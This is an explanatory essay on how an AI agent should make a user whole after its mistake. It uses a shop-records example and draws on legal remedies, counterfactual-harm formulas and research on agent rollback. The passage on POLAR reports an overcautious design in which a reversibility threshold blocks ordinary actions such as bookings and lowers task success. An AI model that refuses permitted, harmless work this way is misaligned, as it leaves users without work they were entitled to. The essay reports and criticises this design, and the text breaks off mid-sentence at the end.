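# What it should mean for an AI agent to make a harmed user whole

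## The question, the three targets and the legal words needed

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person by acting on files, accounts and websites. Agents sometimes make mistakes that leave the user worse off, such as deleting a folder, buying a ticket for the wrong day, or giving false advice that the user follows. The agent often still has the access it had when it did the damage, so it can act again to repair the harm. The question of what this second action should aim to achieve has a long history in law, where it is part of the study of remedies.

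Remedies are what a person gets after winning a legal dispute. Their best-known purpose is to make the injured person whole, which *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) explains as restoring people to the condition they would have been in "but for" the wrong. Courts also use remedies to punish and to take away what a wrongdoer gained, but a user with a damaged account mostly wants to be made whole. The condition she would have been in never existed, whereas most people who hear that someone should be made whole probably picture her getting back what she had. The two are often the same, but they differ in the case that follows.

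### Mara's order records

Mara runs an online shop. On Monday she asks an agent to move her order records to a new system before a sale on Friday. The agent overwrites the live records, and nobody finds the fault until Wednesday. There is a backup from Sunday night. The orders taken since then are worth $1,200 in profit, and someone can re-enter them by hand for $300. The sale needs the new system and would add $4,000 in profit.

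One might try to do three things for her on Wednesday. Restoration means putting back the thing or state that the harmful act changed, so the agent would load Sunday's backup and get the old system running again. Compensation means giving her money or another substitute for what she lost. Fulfilment means delivering the outcome she asked for, late or by another route, so the agent would finish the move, including the orders, and the sale would go ahead.

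These targets can conflict. The sale is two days away, and rebuilding the old system takes hours away from work on the new one. An agent that continues the move while the records are still damaged may carry the damage into the new system. Even a generous payment does not help a customer whose parcel never ships.

### Position and means

Restoration, compensation and fulfilment involve two separate questions: which position Mara should end up in and how to get her there.

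Making Mara whole could mean putting her in at least three different positions. The earlier state is how things stood just before the agent acted, with the old system holding every order up to that minute. Sunday's backup comes close but lacks whatever customers bought between the backup and the overwriting. The no-harm position is where Mara would be now if the harmful act had not happened, which by Wednesday includes orders that did not yet exist when the agent went wrong. The promised position is where she would be if the agent had done the task as agreed, with the new system ready for Friday. How much money separates these positions depends on the baseline, the real or hypothetical state against which one measures a loss.

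A remedy can be in kind, giving the person the very thing due to her, or it can give her a substitute, usually money. Either means can be used with any of the positions.

| Position to aim at | In kind | By a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier state | Rebuild the records as they stood just before the overwriting | Pay Mara what those records were worth to her at that moment |
| No-harm position | Load the backup and re-enter the orders taken since | Leave the records as they are and pay what their loss costs her |
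| Promised position | Finish the move in time for the sale | Pay the profit that the sale would have added |

The three targets are different kinds of thing. "Compensation" refers to a means and doesn't specify the position the user should end up in. "Fulfilment" refers to both a position, the promised one, and an in-kind way of reaching it. "Restoration" usually suggests a return to the earlier state in kind, though people also use the word for the no-harm position. An instruction for an agent to "compensate the user" is therefore incomplete, because two designers could both follow it and arrive at very different sums.

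Courts have long used money to reach more than one of these positions. In the House of Lords case *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Co* (1880), a company had taken coal from under another man's land without permission and damaged the houses above. Lord Blackburn said that damages, the money a court awards for a wrong, should put the injured party where he would have been without the wrong, which is the no-harm position. For a broken contract, courts aim for the promised position. In the UK Supreme Court case *Morris-Garner v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018), two people had agreed not to compete for three years with One Step, a company supporting young people leaving care, but competed anyway. The lower courts had allowed damages equal to the fee One Step might reasonably have charged to release them from the promise. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a judge to measure One Step's actual financial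 loss, because contract damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the promise had been kept.

The same judgment describes a court's power, dating from an Act of 1858, to award money in place of an order it could have made. The order and the money then serve the same purpose. Stackpoole (2020) makes the general point in *Adequacy of Damages* that an order can compel the defendant to do what she owed or to restore the claimant to the position that performance would have produced, and that damages aim to reach that same position "as far as money can".

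Courts can also order relief in kind for wrongs that don't involve a promise. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2026), a statement of US law written mainly for courts, covers injunctions and other specific relief alongside damages in its volume on remedies. According to the Institute, an injunction can be used to reverse the effects of a wrong that is already complete, which is what loading Mara's backup does in software.

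Getting the means right does not guarantee a good result, because what a person asked for can no longer serve its purpose if it comes too late. In *Duties and Damages*, Webb (2020) imagines a driver who promises someone a lift to the airport, for a flight to a friend's wedding, and never turns up. By the time a court could order the lift, the passenger has missed both the flight and the wedding and has no other reason to go to the airport. In Mara's case, by contrast, fulfilment keeps some of its value after the deadline. If the agent finishes the move on Saturday, she has missed the sale but still has the new system she wanted.

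### Wrongs, duties and orders

A wrong is a breach of a duty that one person owes another, and a harm is a setback to someone's interests. They usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse. Webb separates them with the example of a careless driver who hits nobody, and who has therefore broken a duty of care without causing a loss to make good. Similarly, if an agent overwrites a folder that the user has a perfect copy of, somebody should probably be told about the mistake, but there may be nothing to repair.

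A person can also be harmed without being wronged. Suppose a courier earns less this week because Mara's orders have vanished. Courts in common-law countries (those whose law descends from England's) generally refuse claims for purely financial loss where the claimant's own property is undamaged. An agent that tried to make good every bad consequence of its mistake would be doing far more than the law requires of anyone.

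Most of the duties that matter here come from contract and tort. A contract creates duties that the parties chose. A tort is a private wrong, such as negligent injury or deceit, that does not depend on any agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, the injured person, not the state, brings the claim, and the remedy is ordinarily damages or, in a narrower range of cases, an injunction. If Mara has agreed terms with the company that supplies the agent, she can rely on that contract. Her customers have no contract with the company, so any claim they had against it would most likely be in tort.

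An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Specific performance is an order to carry out a contract. Lawyers call both equitable orders because they developed in England's separate courts of equity, while the ordinary courts awarded money. A person who disobeys one risks punishment for contempt of court.

The last distinction is between the duty that exists before anything goes wrong and the duty that arises afterwards. The primary duty is to do the job or to take care, and breaking it creates a secondary duty to deal with the consequences. The standard English statement comes from *Photo Production v Securicor* (1980), which legalguide.ie's *Other Discharge* reprints. A security company had agreed to patrol a factory, and its patrolman started a fire that destroyed the building. Lord Wilberforce adopted Lord Diplock's distinction between the primary obligations of a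 contract and a secondary obligation to pay compensation, which replaces them when the contract ends after a breach. The factory's owners still lost, because the contract excluded the company's liability. The parties can therefore shape the secondary duty in advance, and suppliers of AI systems have a strong incentive to try to limit theirs.

Scholars disagree about how the two duties relate. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes is often taken to have held that a contract obliges a person only to pay damages if he does not perform. If that were right, nobody ever owed Mara a working system, only a sum of money if she did not get one. Webb replies that a "no parking" sign means drivers must not park there, and a driver who parks and pays the fine has ignored the sign, not accepted an offer. Webb's view seems the better account of what people mean by a duty, but it does not settle what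 a court should order now, because a judge can have good reasons for refusing to compel something the defendant plainly ought to have done.

Mara's situation on Wednesday doesn't fit neatly into either stage. Someone has already failed to take care of her records, so there is now a duty to put that right. The original duty to complete the move also still applies, because the deadline has not passed.

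### An unsettled vocabulary

Writers on AI do not share these terms. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, studied AI supply chains, the networks of companies whose models, data and tools go into a single product, and proposed four words for responses to harm:

- Recourse: the responsible party or the harmed one halts the harm.
- Repair: someone corrects the harm, with the intention of returning the harmed party to a prior state.
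- Reparation: the harmed party receives compensation.
- Prevention: someone reduces the harm before it occurs.

They offer the scheme because the existing words mean different things to different audiences. In machine learning, "recourse" commonly refers to the steps a person can take to reverse an automated decision, such as a refused loan, rather than to halting a harm. Lemley and Casey divide remedies into compensatory and preventative ones and count the literal undoing of harm as preventative, so loading Mara's backup is prevention under their division but repair under the scheme. "Restitution" can mean giving back what was taken or making up for a loss, and in the American Law Institute's work on torts it refers to recovering a wrongdoer's profits.

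The worked example from Hopkins and colleagues also uses "repair" to mean correcting a system rather than restoring the person harmed. A company updates the software that turns doctors' speech into text, and the new version mishears some medical terms from doctors with certain accents. The errors flow into patient records, and from there into another company's model for spotting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. That model begins to misjudge risk, doctors respond less to patients in danger, and several hospitals drop the product. Switching the model off is recourse, and licensing discounts or damages are reparation. The repairs are things like a better version of the speech software, which corrects the system but does not return a patient whom the doctors overlooked to any prior state. An agent's designer needs to distinguish correcting the system from restoring the person, because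 fixing the bug that overwrote Mara's records does not restore them.

None of the four words covers fulfilment. A user whose task was not done can see the harm stopped, get her earlier state back and receive some money, and still not have what she wanted.

### Who is involved, and what an agent can do

Cases like Mara's involve five parties. The agent is the software that acts. The developer built the underlying model. The deployer is the person or company that puts the agent to work and decides what it may do. In Mara's case, we assume the deployer is a software company that offers the agent to small shops by subscription. Mara is the user. Her customers and the courier are third parties, who are harmed even though they asked the agent for nothing.

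Real arrangements can involve more parties. Hopkins and colleagues count six roles, including suppliers of data and computing power and the intermediaries who adapt models for particular uses. Each party can blame another. A deployer may say that a change to the model caused the fault, and the developer may reply that the deployer connected the model badly. Meanwhile, the user goes from one support desk to the next. If the agent itself responds, it can start repairing the damage before anyone has settled who was at fault.

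The agent has fairly few options. It can stop the loss from growing. On Wednesday it should write nothing more to Mara's records and make sure that no routine process deletes Sunday's backup. It can undo what it did, if there is a copy to restore or a way to reverse the action. It can redo the task properly. It can report what happened to Mara and the deployer, which restores nothing by itself but lets people who know more decide what to do next. It can issue a refund or credit up to some limit, if the deployer has authorized it to. And it can escalate the matter to a person with wider powers.

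An agent has no money and no legal personality, which is the standing to own property, make contracts and be sued in one's own name. When an agent "pays" Mara a $50 refund, it moves the deployer's money. Lemley and Casey similarly note that a judge might order a robot to pay for the damage it causes, but realistically the designer or owner would pay. They also thought it hard to order a robot to do anything, because it could not directly obey an order unless someone had written it in computer code. This has become easier since 2019 because agents now take instructions in ordinary language, but a court can still threaten only a person or a company with contempt for disobeying an order.

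Authority matters for the other options as well as for payment. The agent may be technically able to load the backup within minutes of finding the fault, but doing so could erase any recent orders that survive in the damaged files, and it might take time Mara would rather spend preparing for Friday. She knows how much the sale matters to her business and which customers will wait, and the agent may know neither.

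## Against what should the loss be measured?

American lawyers use the term "rightful position" for the position a remedy should put someone in. The term is usually associated with the remedies scholar Douglas Laycock. Sherwin (1993), in *An Essay on Private Remedies*, describes it as the position people would be in without the wrong, and adds that the law leaves some effects of a wrong uncorrected. The rightful position is counterfactual, since it depends on what would have happened without the wrong, though lawyers often speak of returning people to it.

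### Mara's loss under each baseline

Suppose the deployer loads Sunday's backup on Wednesday and does nothing else, and Mara misses the sale. Suppose also that $400 of the $1,200 in orders had arrived before the agent overwrote the records. Her loss is the difference between what she has now and what she would have had.

| Baseline | What Mara would have | Her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier state | The old system with the orders taken up to the overwriting | $400 |
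| No-harm position, if she would have kept the old system | The old system with every order up to Wednesday | $1,200 |
| No-harm position, if she would have paid a contractor $500 | The new system, every order and the sale, less the contractor's fee | $4,700 |
| Promised position | The new system, every order and the sale | $5,200 |

If someone re-enters the missing orders for $300, each of the last three figures falls by $900.

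The no-harm position appears twice because it depends on what would have happened instead of the harmful act. If Mara had never used this agent, she might have stayed with the old system and skipped the sale. She might also have hired a competent contractor and had nearly everything the agent promised, in which case the no-harm position differs from the promised one only by the contractor's fee. Similarly, in contract law, when someone turns down an equally good offer, her reliance interest is worth almost as much as her expectation interest.

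We have to infer what Mara would have done from the evidence. If she had asked two contractors for quotes before she subscribed, or had already advertised the sale, she would probably have found another way to get the new system running. If she was only trying the agent out, she may well have kept the old system. The deployer owes Mara $3,500 more if everyone accepts that she would have hired a contractor rather than done nothing, so neither of them is a very reliable witness.

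### The philosophers' account of harm

Philosophers trying to define harm have argued about the same comparison. On the most widely accepted view, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off overall without it. This baseline is close to the no-harm position. A rival view defines harm as losing some quantity of a good, so its baseline is closer to the earlier state. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that the rival view cannot connect a loss to its cause. If a user's investments shrink while an AI assistant manages them, she has lost money whether the assistant blundered or the market fell. One can tell these cases apart only by asking what would have happened otherwise.

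The comparative account also has problems. The philosopher Ben Bradley, quoted in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace the notion. He thought two problems were especially serious.

One is pre-emption, where another cause would have done the same damage. In Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on the comparative account the heart attack did him no harm, which is hard to believe. Similarly, if a failing disk would have destroyed the old system on Monday evening, Mara would have had no live records by Wednesday even without the agent, but the agent still destroyed them.

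The other problem is telling a harm from a failure to benefit. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the decision is a harm under the account, even though Robin had no claim to them. Beckers and colleagues then change the story so that Robin has been Batman's caddie for years and has received new clubs at the start of every season. In this version, it sounds right to say that Batman harmed him. The problem matters a good deal for AI agents because an agent could almost always have done more for its user. While moving Mara's records, the agent could perhaps have noticed that she was overpaying for postage, but she can hardly ask the deployer to compensate her because it didn't.

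The caddie's case differs from the ordinary one in its default, the conduct or result that people treat as normal when they compare. Richens and colleagues give a medical example. A passer-by with no duty to help leaves a sick person untreated, and the person dies. A doctor whose guidelines require treatment does the same, and the patient also dies. The passer-by's natural default is no treatment, so the harm is zero, while the doctor's is the required treatment, so the expected harm is greater than zero. An agent that has accepted a job looks much more like the doctor.

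### Two definitions for AI systems

Richens and colleagues turn the comparison into a number. Where one can list the possible outcomes, their formula is:

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(y′ under ā | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here h is the harm, a is the agent's action, x is the circumstances that the action could not affect, and y is the outcome. A default action is written ā, and y′ is an outcome it might have produced. U is the user's utility, a number for how well off she is. P is the probability that the default would have led to y′, given what actually happened. Calculating P requires a causal model, M, which is a set of equations describing how each thing depends on others. The sign Σ means adding up over every y′. The term max{0, ...} turns negative differences into zero, so outcomes in which Mara would have done worse under the default don't offset those in which she would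 have done better.

If we measure Mara's utility in dollars, the harm is $1,200 when the default is leaving the old system alone and $5,200 when the default is a competent move to a new one.

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action: a level of well-being, d, that it seems reasonable to expect for the user. An action harms her if it leaves her below d and if that action, as opposed to some alternative, caused her actual outcome instead of a better one. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount like this:

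harm = max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

The utility of what actually happened is u(o), and u(o′) is the utility of the outcome used for comparison. If several comparisons are possible, the harm is the largest result. The term min(d, u(o′)) is the smaller of the two values, so a loss that nobody could have avoided isn't counted. Suppose the customary tip is $20, but a diner has only $5 in cash and leaves $1. The harm to the waiter is $4, not $19. Similarly, if Mara's supplier could only have sent enough stock for her to make $2,500 in profit from the sale, her loss against the promised position is $3,700, even if more was promised.

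The definition also depends on what "caused" means. Under the ordinary but-for test, the agent caused the loss only if the records would have survived without its act. They would not have, because the failing disk would have destroyed them. Beckers and colleagues use a broader test, from Halpern's earlier work, which lets one hold some facts as they actually were while changing the action. The disk destroyed no live records, because the agent had already overwritten them. If one holds that fact fixed and removes the overwriting, the records survive, so the agent caused the loss.

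Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict on pre-emption by counting only an act's direct effect on the victim and leaving out its effect on the other threat. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to choose which effects count. Richens and colleagues answer with a case where the broader test goes wrong. An officer leaves a soldier to drown. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier during a rescue, and another shoots him because there is none, so he dies either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier, and the officer's inaction counts as a harm. The example is contrived, but it shows that the broader test can lead us to blame someone who could not have changed the outcome.

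The choice of alternatives can matter as much as the test of causation. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that avoids a worse collision by steering into a safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob. If the car could only hit the fence or carry on, its manufacturer can say that the car prevented something worse. Bob says that it should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. His complaint is much stronger if alerting him counts as one of the car's options. When an agent is about to overwrite a shop's live records, asking the owner first surely counts as one of its options.

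### A case where the baselines disagree

Both groups work through the same medical example and get different numbers. A disease kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% of patients survive with either treatment.

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default of no treatment. Treatment 1 leaves nobody worse off than they would have been untreated, so its harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

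Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at being cured and compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. By this measure, treatment 2 causes all the deaths that follow it, so its harm is 0.2. After treatment 1, 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of patients die, and 80% of those would have survived with treatment 2, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

Both methods rank treatment 1 as less harmful. They disagree about whether the doctor's choice harms anyone who dies after receiving it, and resolving a similar disagreement would determine what a deployer has to compensate. Suppose Mara's agent had given up on Monday and left the old system untouched. She would have lost nothing compared with leaving the records alone, but $4,000 compared with the promised position. Beckers and colleagues raise this point against Richens and colleagues, arguing that if the default is no treatment,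 a doctor does no harm by treating nobody.

Richens and colleagues can reply that nobody has to use that default, and their example of the doctor with a duty to treat uses a different one. That seems right, but someone then has to choose the baseline before the calculation starts, and a bad choice can hide harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the usual medicine to a patient with a rare allergy. If prescribing it is also the default, the formula gives zero harm because it compares the action with itself. A deployer that made its own standard procedure the default would likewise get zero every time the procedure wiped a shop's records. It would be better to start with what the deployer agreed to do for Mara, and then consider the evidence of what she would have done without it.

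### Later uses and criticisms

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to systems that make a series of decisions. At each step it compares two actions. The harm rate is the share of individuals who do worse under the action that is better on average, and the harm value is the expected size of their loss. The harm rate can be high even when the average improves, so an agent that serves thousands of shops could have an excellent overall record and still leave many people in Mara's position.

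Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found a trap in comparing options two at a time. They rank outcomes for tuberculosis patients from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects) and invent three options:

- No treatment: one patient in six dies (1), and the rest keep the dormant disease (4).
- Strong antibiotics: half end up with a highly resistant infection (2), and half recover with side effects (5).
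- Weak antibiotics: five in six end up with a less resistant infection (3), and one in six recovers fully (6).

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak ones. Someone who always switches to the option that helps more people than it harms can therefore end up back at the option they started with. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility, which gives a consistent ranking once someone has decided how good each outcome is.

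The circle arises because the baseline changes with each comparison and because counting people ignores the size of each harm. An agent choosing between remedies can avoid it by measuring every option in dollars against one fixed baseline, since each option then gets a single number. Average utility is a sensible guide for choosing a policy in advance, but it is much less useful once a particular shop has lost its records.

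Sawant and Stensrud also raise a harder problem. Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome under two different treatments, so even a perfect trial often gives only a range for the share of patients harmed. The problem is probably smaller in software, where an engineer can rerun the move correctly on a copy of the backup and see the result. But a test like that can't show whether Mara would have hired a contractor.

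A deployer that wants to know how an agent measures a user's loss would do better to have it record its baseline and calculations than to infer them from good conduct. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) treats an AI system as if it acts on an internal causal model, and assumes that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in a familiar setting. The paper proves that even then, an observer who sees only the decisions and their results can narrow the harm the system expects from a decision to a range, but generally cannot determine it exactly. This is because different internal models can fit the same behaviour but imply different outcomes for the same person under the alternative decision.

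### Time and chance

The size of a loss can change between the mistake and the repair. Suppose an agent buys a non-refundable train ticket for the wrong day. The right ticket cost $200 on Monday, when the agent made the mistake, and costs $350 on Wednesday, when the user notices. If the loss is valued as of Monday, the user gets $200, which is not enough to buy the right ticket. If the price has instead fallen to $120, she gets $80 too much. Courts have often started from the date of the wrong and moved to a later one where the early date would be unfair. For an agent's repairs, the most sensible date seems to be the day the user could reasonably have bought a replacement after learning of the mistake. She then gets enough to buy the ticket, but if she waits longer and the price rises, she bears the increase.

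The date matters for Mara too. On Wednesday the $4,000 from the sale is only at risk, and an agent that wrote it off would have no reason to try to save it.

Later events can also shrink the loss. If the payment service that every shop relies on breaks down on Friday, Mara would have sold nothing even with a perfect new system, so the $4,000 no longer counts toward the loss. The formula from Richens and colleagues allows for this because P depends on what actually happened. The agent also destroyed the records, but the failing disk would have wiped them that evening anyway, so paying Mara $1,200 for them would leave her better off than she would have been without the agent. Strictly applied, the rightful position gives her nothing for them. Many people will find that hard to accept, and courts have not treated such cases consistently.

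Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice steals money from Bob's account and a sympathetic colleague then gives Bob the same amount. They still count the full amount as harm done by Alice, because the colleague's kindness should not cancel her wrong. Similarly, if Mara's customers gave her $1,200, the deployer could not fairly count their gift as its own repair.

Often nobody can say whether the user would have got the gain. Suppose there was a 40% chance that a competent move would have been ready by Friday. One approach pays the full $4,000 if success was more likely than not and nothing otherwise, so Mara would get nothing. The other treats the chance itself as something she lost and pays 40% of $4,000, or $1,600. The formula from Richens and colleagues gives this second figure because it multiplies each possible loss by its probability. Courts use both approaches, in different kinds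 of case.

For a deployer with many users, paying each one for the lost chance seems fairer. If 100 shops each had a 40% chance of making $4,000, together they lost about $160,000. All-or-nothing payment gives them nothing, because each shop's gain was less likely than not, while paying each shop $1,600 gives the right total. Each shop still gets the wrong amount, since it would have made either $4,000 or nothing.

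Chance also affects what the agent should try next, and the choice of baseline can reverse the answer. Beckers and colleagues compare a medicine that keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, and an operation that either cures her, with a utility of 1, or kills her, with a utility of 0. Suppose the operation kills one patient in ten. If the default is full health, the medicine does a harm of 0.5 and the operation an expected harm of 0.1, so the operation is better. If the patient has grown used to being stable and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and the operation an expected harm of 0.05, so the medicine is better. Rebuilding Mara's old system is like the medicine, and continuing the move is like the operation. If her loss is measured against the old system, the rebuild leaves her with no loss and the move is a needless risk. If it is measured against the promised position,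 the rebuild costs her $4,000 for certain, and a risky attempt to finish by Friday may be less harmful.

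## Restoring the earlier state

Strict restoration would return Mara's shop to its state on Monday just before the agent overwrote her records. Courts that undo transactions and programmers who undo computer operations have both found that returning exactly to an earlier state is often impossible and sometimes unwise.

### Going back in law

Lawyers' oldest name for this remedy is *restitutio in integrum*, Latin for restoration to the original condition. A Roman magistrate could grant it to someone who had entered a transaction under threats, or while too young to judge it, and this cancelled the transaction's legal effect. English judges also use the phrase for the aim of damages in the *Livingstone* case, which is to put the injured person in the no-harm position. A lawyer who promises Mara *restitutio in integrum* could therefore mean restoring her old records or paying her money.

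The closest modern equivalent is rescission, which unwinds a contract that someone entered because of, for example, a false statement or a threat. Both sides give back what they received. If a seller lies to Mara about a delivery van's mileage, she can return the van and recover the price.

Both sides must give back what they received, so a person who has used up what she got can lose the remedy. In *Clarke v Dickson* (1858), an English court refused to unwind a purchase of mining shares, partly because the company had changed its form since the buyer took them. One judge remarked that a person tricked into buying a cake can return it only if she hasn't eaten it.

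Courts later became more flexible. In *Erlanger v New Sombrero Phosphate Co* (1878), promoters had bought the lease of an island for £55,000 and sold it for £110,000 to a company they had set up, without properly disclosing their interest. The company had already dug up some of the phosphate, so it could not return the island as it was. The House of Lords unwound the sale anyway and made the company account for its profits from the mining. Lord Blackburn explained that a court could do what was "practically just" even if it could not restore the parties precisely.

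A court can also order someone to return another person's property. English judges can choose whether to do so, and they usually award money instead if the owner can easily buy a replacement, so they are more likely to order the return of a wedding album than a printer. They may also refuse restoration when it would cost far more than it is worth.

One American rule deals directly with automated software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted. Its section 10 covers an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's "electronic agent", meaning a program that acts or responds without a human reviewing each step. Suppose a customer wants 10 mugs from Mara's shop but types 100, and the shop's software gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She can escape the order if she meets three conditions:

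- She promptly tells Mara about the error and that she did not mean to order 100.
- She takes reasonable steps to return the mugs, or to destroy them if Mara prefers.
- She has not used the mugs or gained anything from them.

Mara cannot remove this right in her terms of sale, but she can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation screen.

The rule fits AI agents awkwardly because it protects people from errors they make themselves while using someone else's software. When a user's own agent buys a ticket for the wrong day, the user has made no error, and the airline's website may have offered a chance to correct the date. She would probably have to rely on the airline's refund terms or on the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely helps if the airline had no reason to suspect an error. Her agent's deployer could still adopt the idea of a confirmation screen by having the agent show her the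 date before it pays.

### Going back in software

The simplest method is checkpoint and rollback. A system saves a copy of its state (a checkpoint), such as Sunday's backup, and if something goes wrong, it replaces the current state with that copy (a rollback). This works even if nobody understands the mistake, but it loses any changes made between the copy and the mistake. Many databases also keep a log of every change, so an engineer can load the backup and replay the log until just before the agent's first bad entry. For Mara, this would recover the $400 in orders that arrived before the overwriting.

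An exact inverse reverses one action and changes nothing else. If the agent changed a price from $12 to $15, it can restore the old price as long as there is a record of it. The agent has to reverse connected actions one at a time, starting with the most recent. Deletion has no inverse unless a copy of the data survives, which is why many systems move deleted files to a recycle bin first.

Neither method is much use when a job passes through several organizations, since an agent that books a trip cannot roll back the airline's database. A design from 1987 called the saga offers a way around this. It splits a long job into steps that take effect one at a time and pairs each step with a compensating action, a later step that counteracts it. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, give the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then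 cannot get a car. It should cancel the hotel and then the flight. In general, if the steps T₁ to Tₖ have succeeded and the next one fails, the system runs their compensating actions, C, in reverse:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

In this literature, "compensation" means an action that counteracts an earlier one, not a payment. Cancelling a flight compensates for booking it even if the airline keeps the whole fare. A programmer could truthfully report a successful compensation to a traveller who has lost $200, while a lawyer would say that nobody had compensated her.

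RAC adds this kind of recovery to existing agents. It intercepts each call the agent makes to a tool, such as a function that books flights, and records the call in a log before running it. When a call fails, RAC does the following:

1. It tries again if the error looks temporary.
2. If that doesn't work, it looks for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If there is none, it goes through the logged calls in reverse. For each one it finds the compensating tool, fills in details such as the booking's confirmation number, and runs it.
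4. It reports what happened to the agent, which then decides what to do next.

The agent's language model therefore doesn't have to work out how to clean up after itself, which models often do badly. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the researchers made the third booking fail. RAC left no stray bookings in two of three runs, and a rival system that plans its recovery in advance did so in one. Ordinary agents failed every time, even with instructions on how to recover. When Perera and colleagues repeated the test with a more advanced model, every system failed all three runs. These tests had too few runs to establish how reliable RAC is, but they suggest that a better model won't solve the problem by itself.

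A system can also undo more than it needs to. After the researchers removed its usual limits, the rival system made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations on a scheduling task that had become impossible before it gave up.

RAC's own weakness is that it assumes a tool has no effects to undo whenever it cannot find a compensating action for that tool. But a tool may lack a compensating action because its effects are too severe to undo, as when it permanently wipes a disk. Perera and colleagues reply that no compensation system could do anything about such a tool. They are right that the damage can't be reversed, but the system could at least tell the user that it remains.

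### Reversible, compensatable and irreversible actions

To give the user an honest report, an agent has to distinguish what it can undo from what it can only counteract. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, sort actions into three classes:

- **Reversible:** the agent can undo the action completely, with nothing left over. Ticking a box on a form that nobody has submitted is an example.
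- **Compensatable:** the action has a lasting effect outside the system, but a later action can counterbalance it. If an agent sends a mistaken notification, it can send a cancellation.
- **Irreversible:** the change is permanent, as when an agent deletes an account's archive or completes a payment.

The TaskVM system operates ordinary applications through the screen. It shows the user the values she wants, the facts that must not change and what the applications currently display. Before a rollback, it lists the steps it can restore and flags the ones it can't. A separate model then checks fresh screenshots, so the agent doesn't certify its own work.

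TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that worked directly from screenshots and 17 for one that made a plan first. TaskVM succeeded in four of the six trials that called for restoring an earlier state. The other two agents failed in all eight of theirs, but neither had a restore command, so this mostly shows the value of providing one. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the agent working from screenshots.

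Yang and colleagues then asked 37 people to compare TaskVM with a chat interface while keeping the agent's results the same. People felt more able to recover from mistakes with TaskVM and trusted it more. Since the results were the same, their extra confidence can't have come from better repairs. A clear undo button is reassuring whether or not it works, so a deployer should test the repairs separately.

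Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a similar classification before the agent acts. An expert writes down how one could undo the effects of each tool, and POLAR gives every proposed action a score from 0 to 1. An irreversible action gets 0. An action with an exact inverse gets w, the expert's confidence in that entry. An action that the agent can only counteract gets

score = w × (1 − loss)

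where the loss is a number for what the counteraction fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. Suppose the expert is certain that a booking can be cancelled (w = 1) but rates the cancellation fee as a loss of 0.25. The score is 0.75, so the agent may not make the booking.

The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, but stronger models often did worse, and the strongest fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on those tasks. Kang and colleagues point out that these scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so POLAR may have stopped some serious mistakes that the scores don't show. Even so, a strict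 rule against actions that are hard to undo would probably stop agents from doing much of what people want, such as sending emails, which is irreversible but usually harmless.

### When there is nothing to restore from

Few agent systems seem able to return to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed research on agents that carry information from one session to the next. It found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, about 6%, and none of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it used. The 435 include surveys, benchmarks and older work in psychology, so the share among actual systems is probably higher.

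Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, and their figure of 27 combines three abilities: correcting the agent's own stored information, undoing a half-finished job, and reversing an effect on the outside world. The last is the rarest and the one harmed users are most likely to need.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied what happens to people when agents fail. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents for agents, using product names, tags and titles. After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 950 against the original news reports and kept 695 in which a real agent's failure arose in its dealings with people. They drafted categories of failure from a random 200 of these and, after more than sixteen revisions, settled on 12, with some incidents able to belong to several. They also recorded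 whether a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions (453 incidents) or the agent did more on its own (242).

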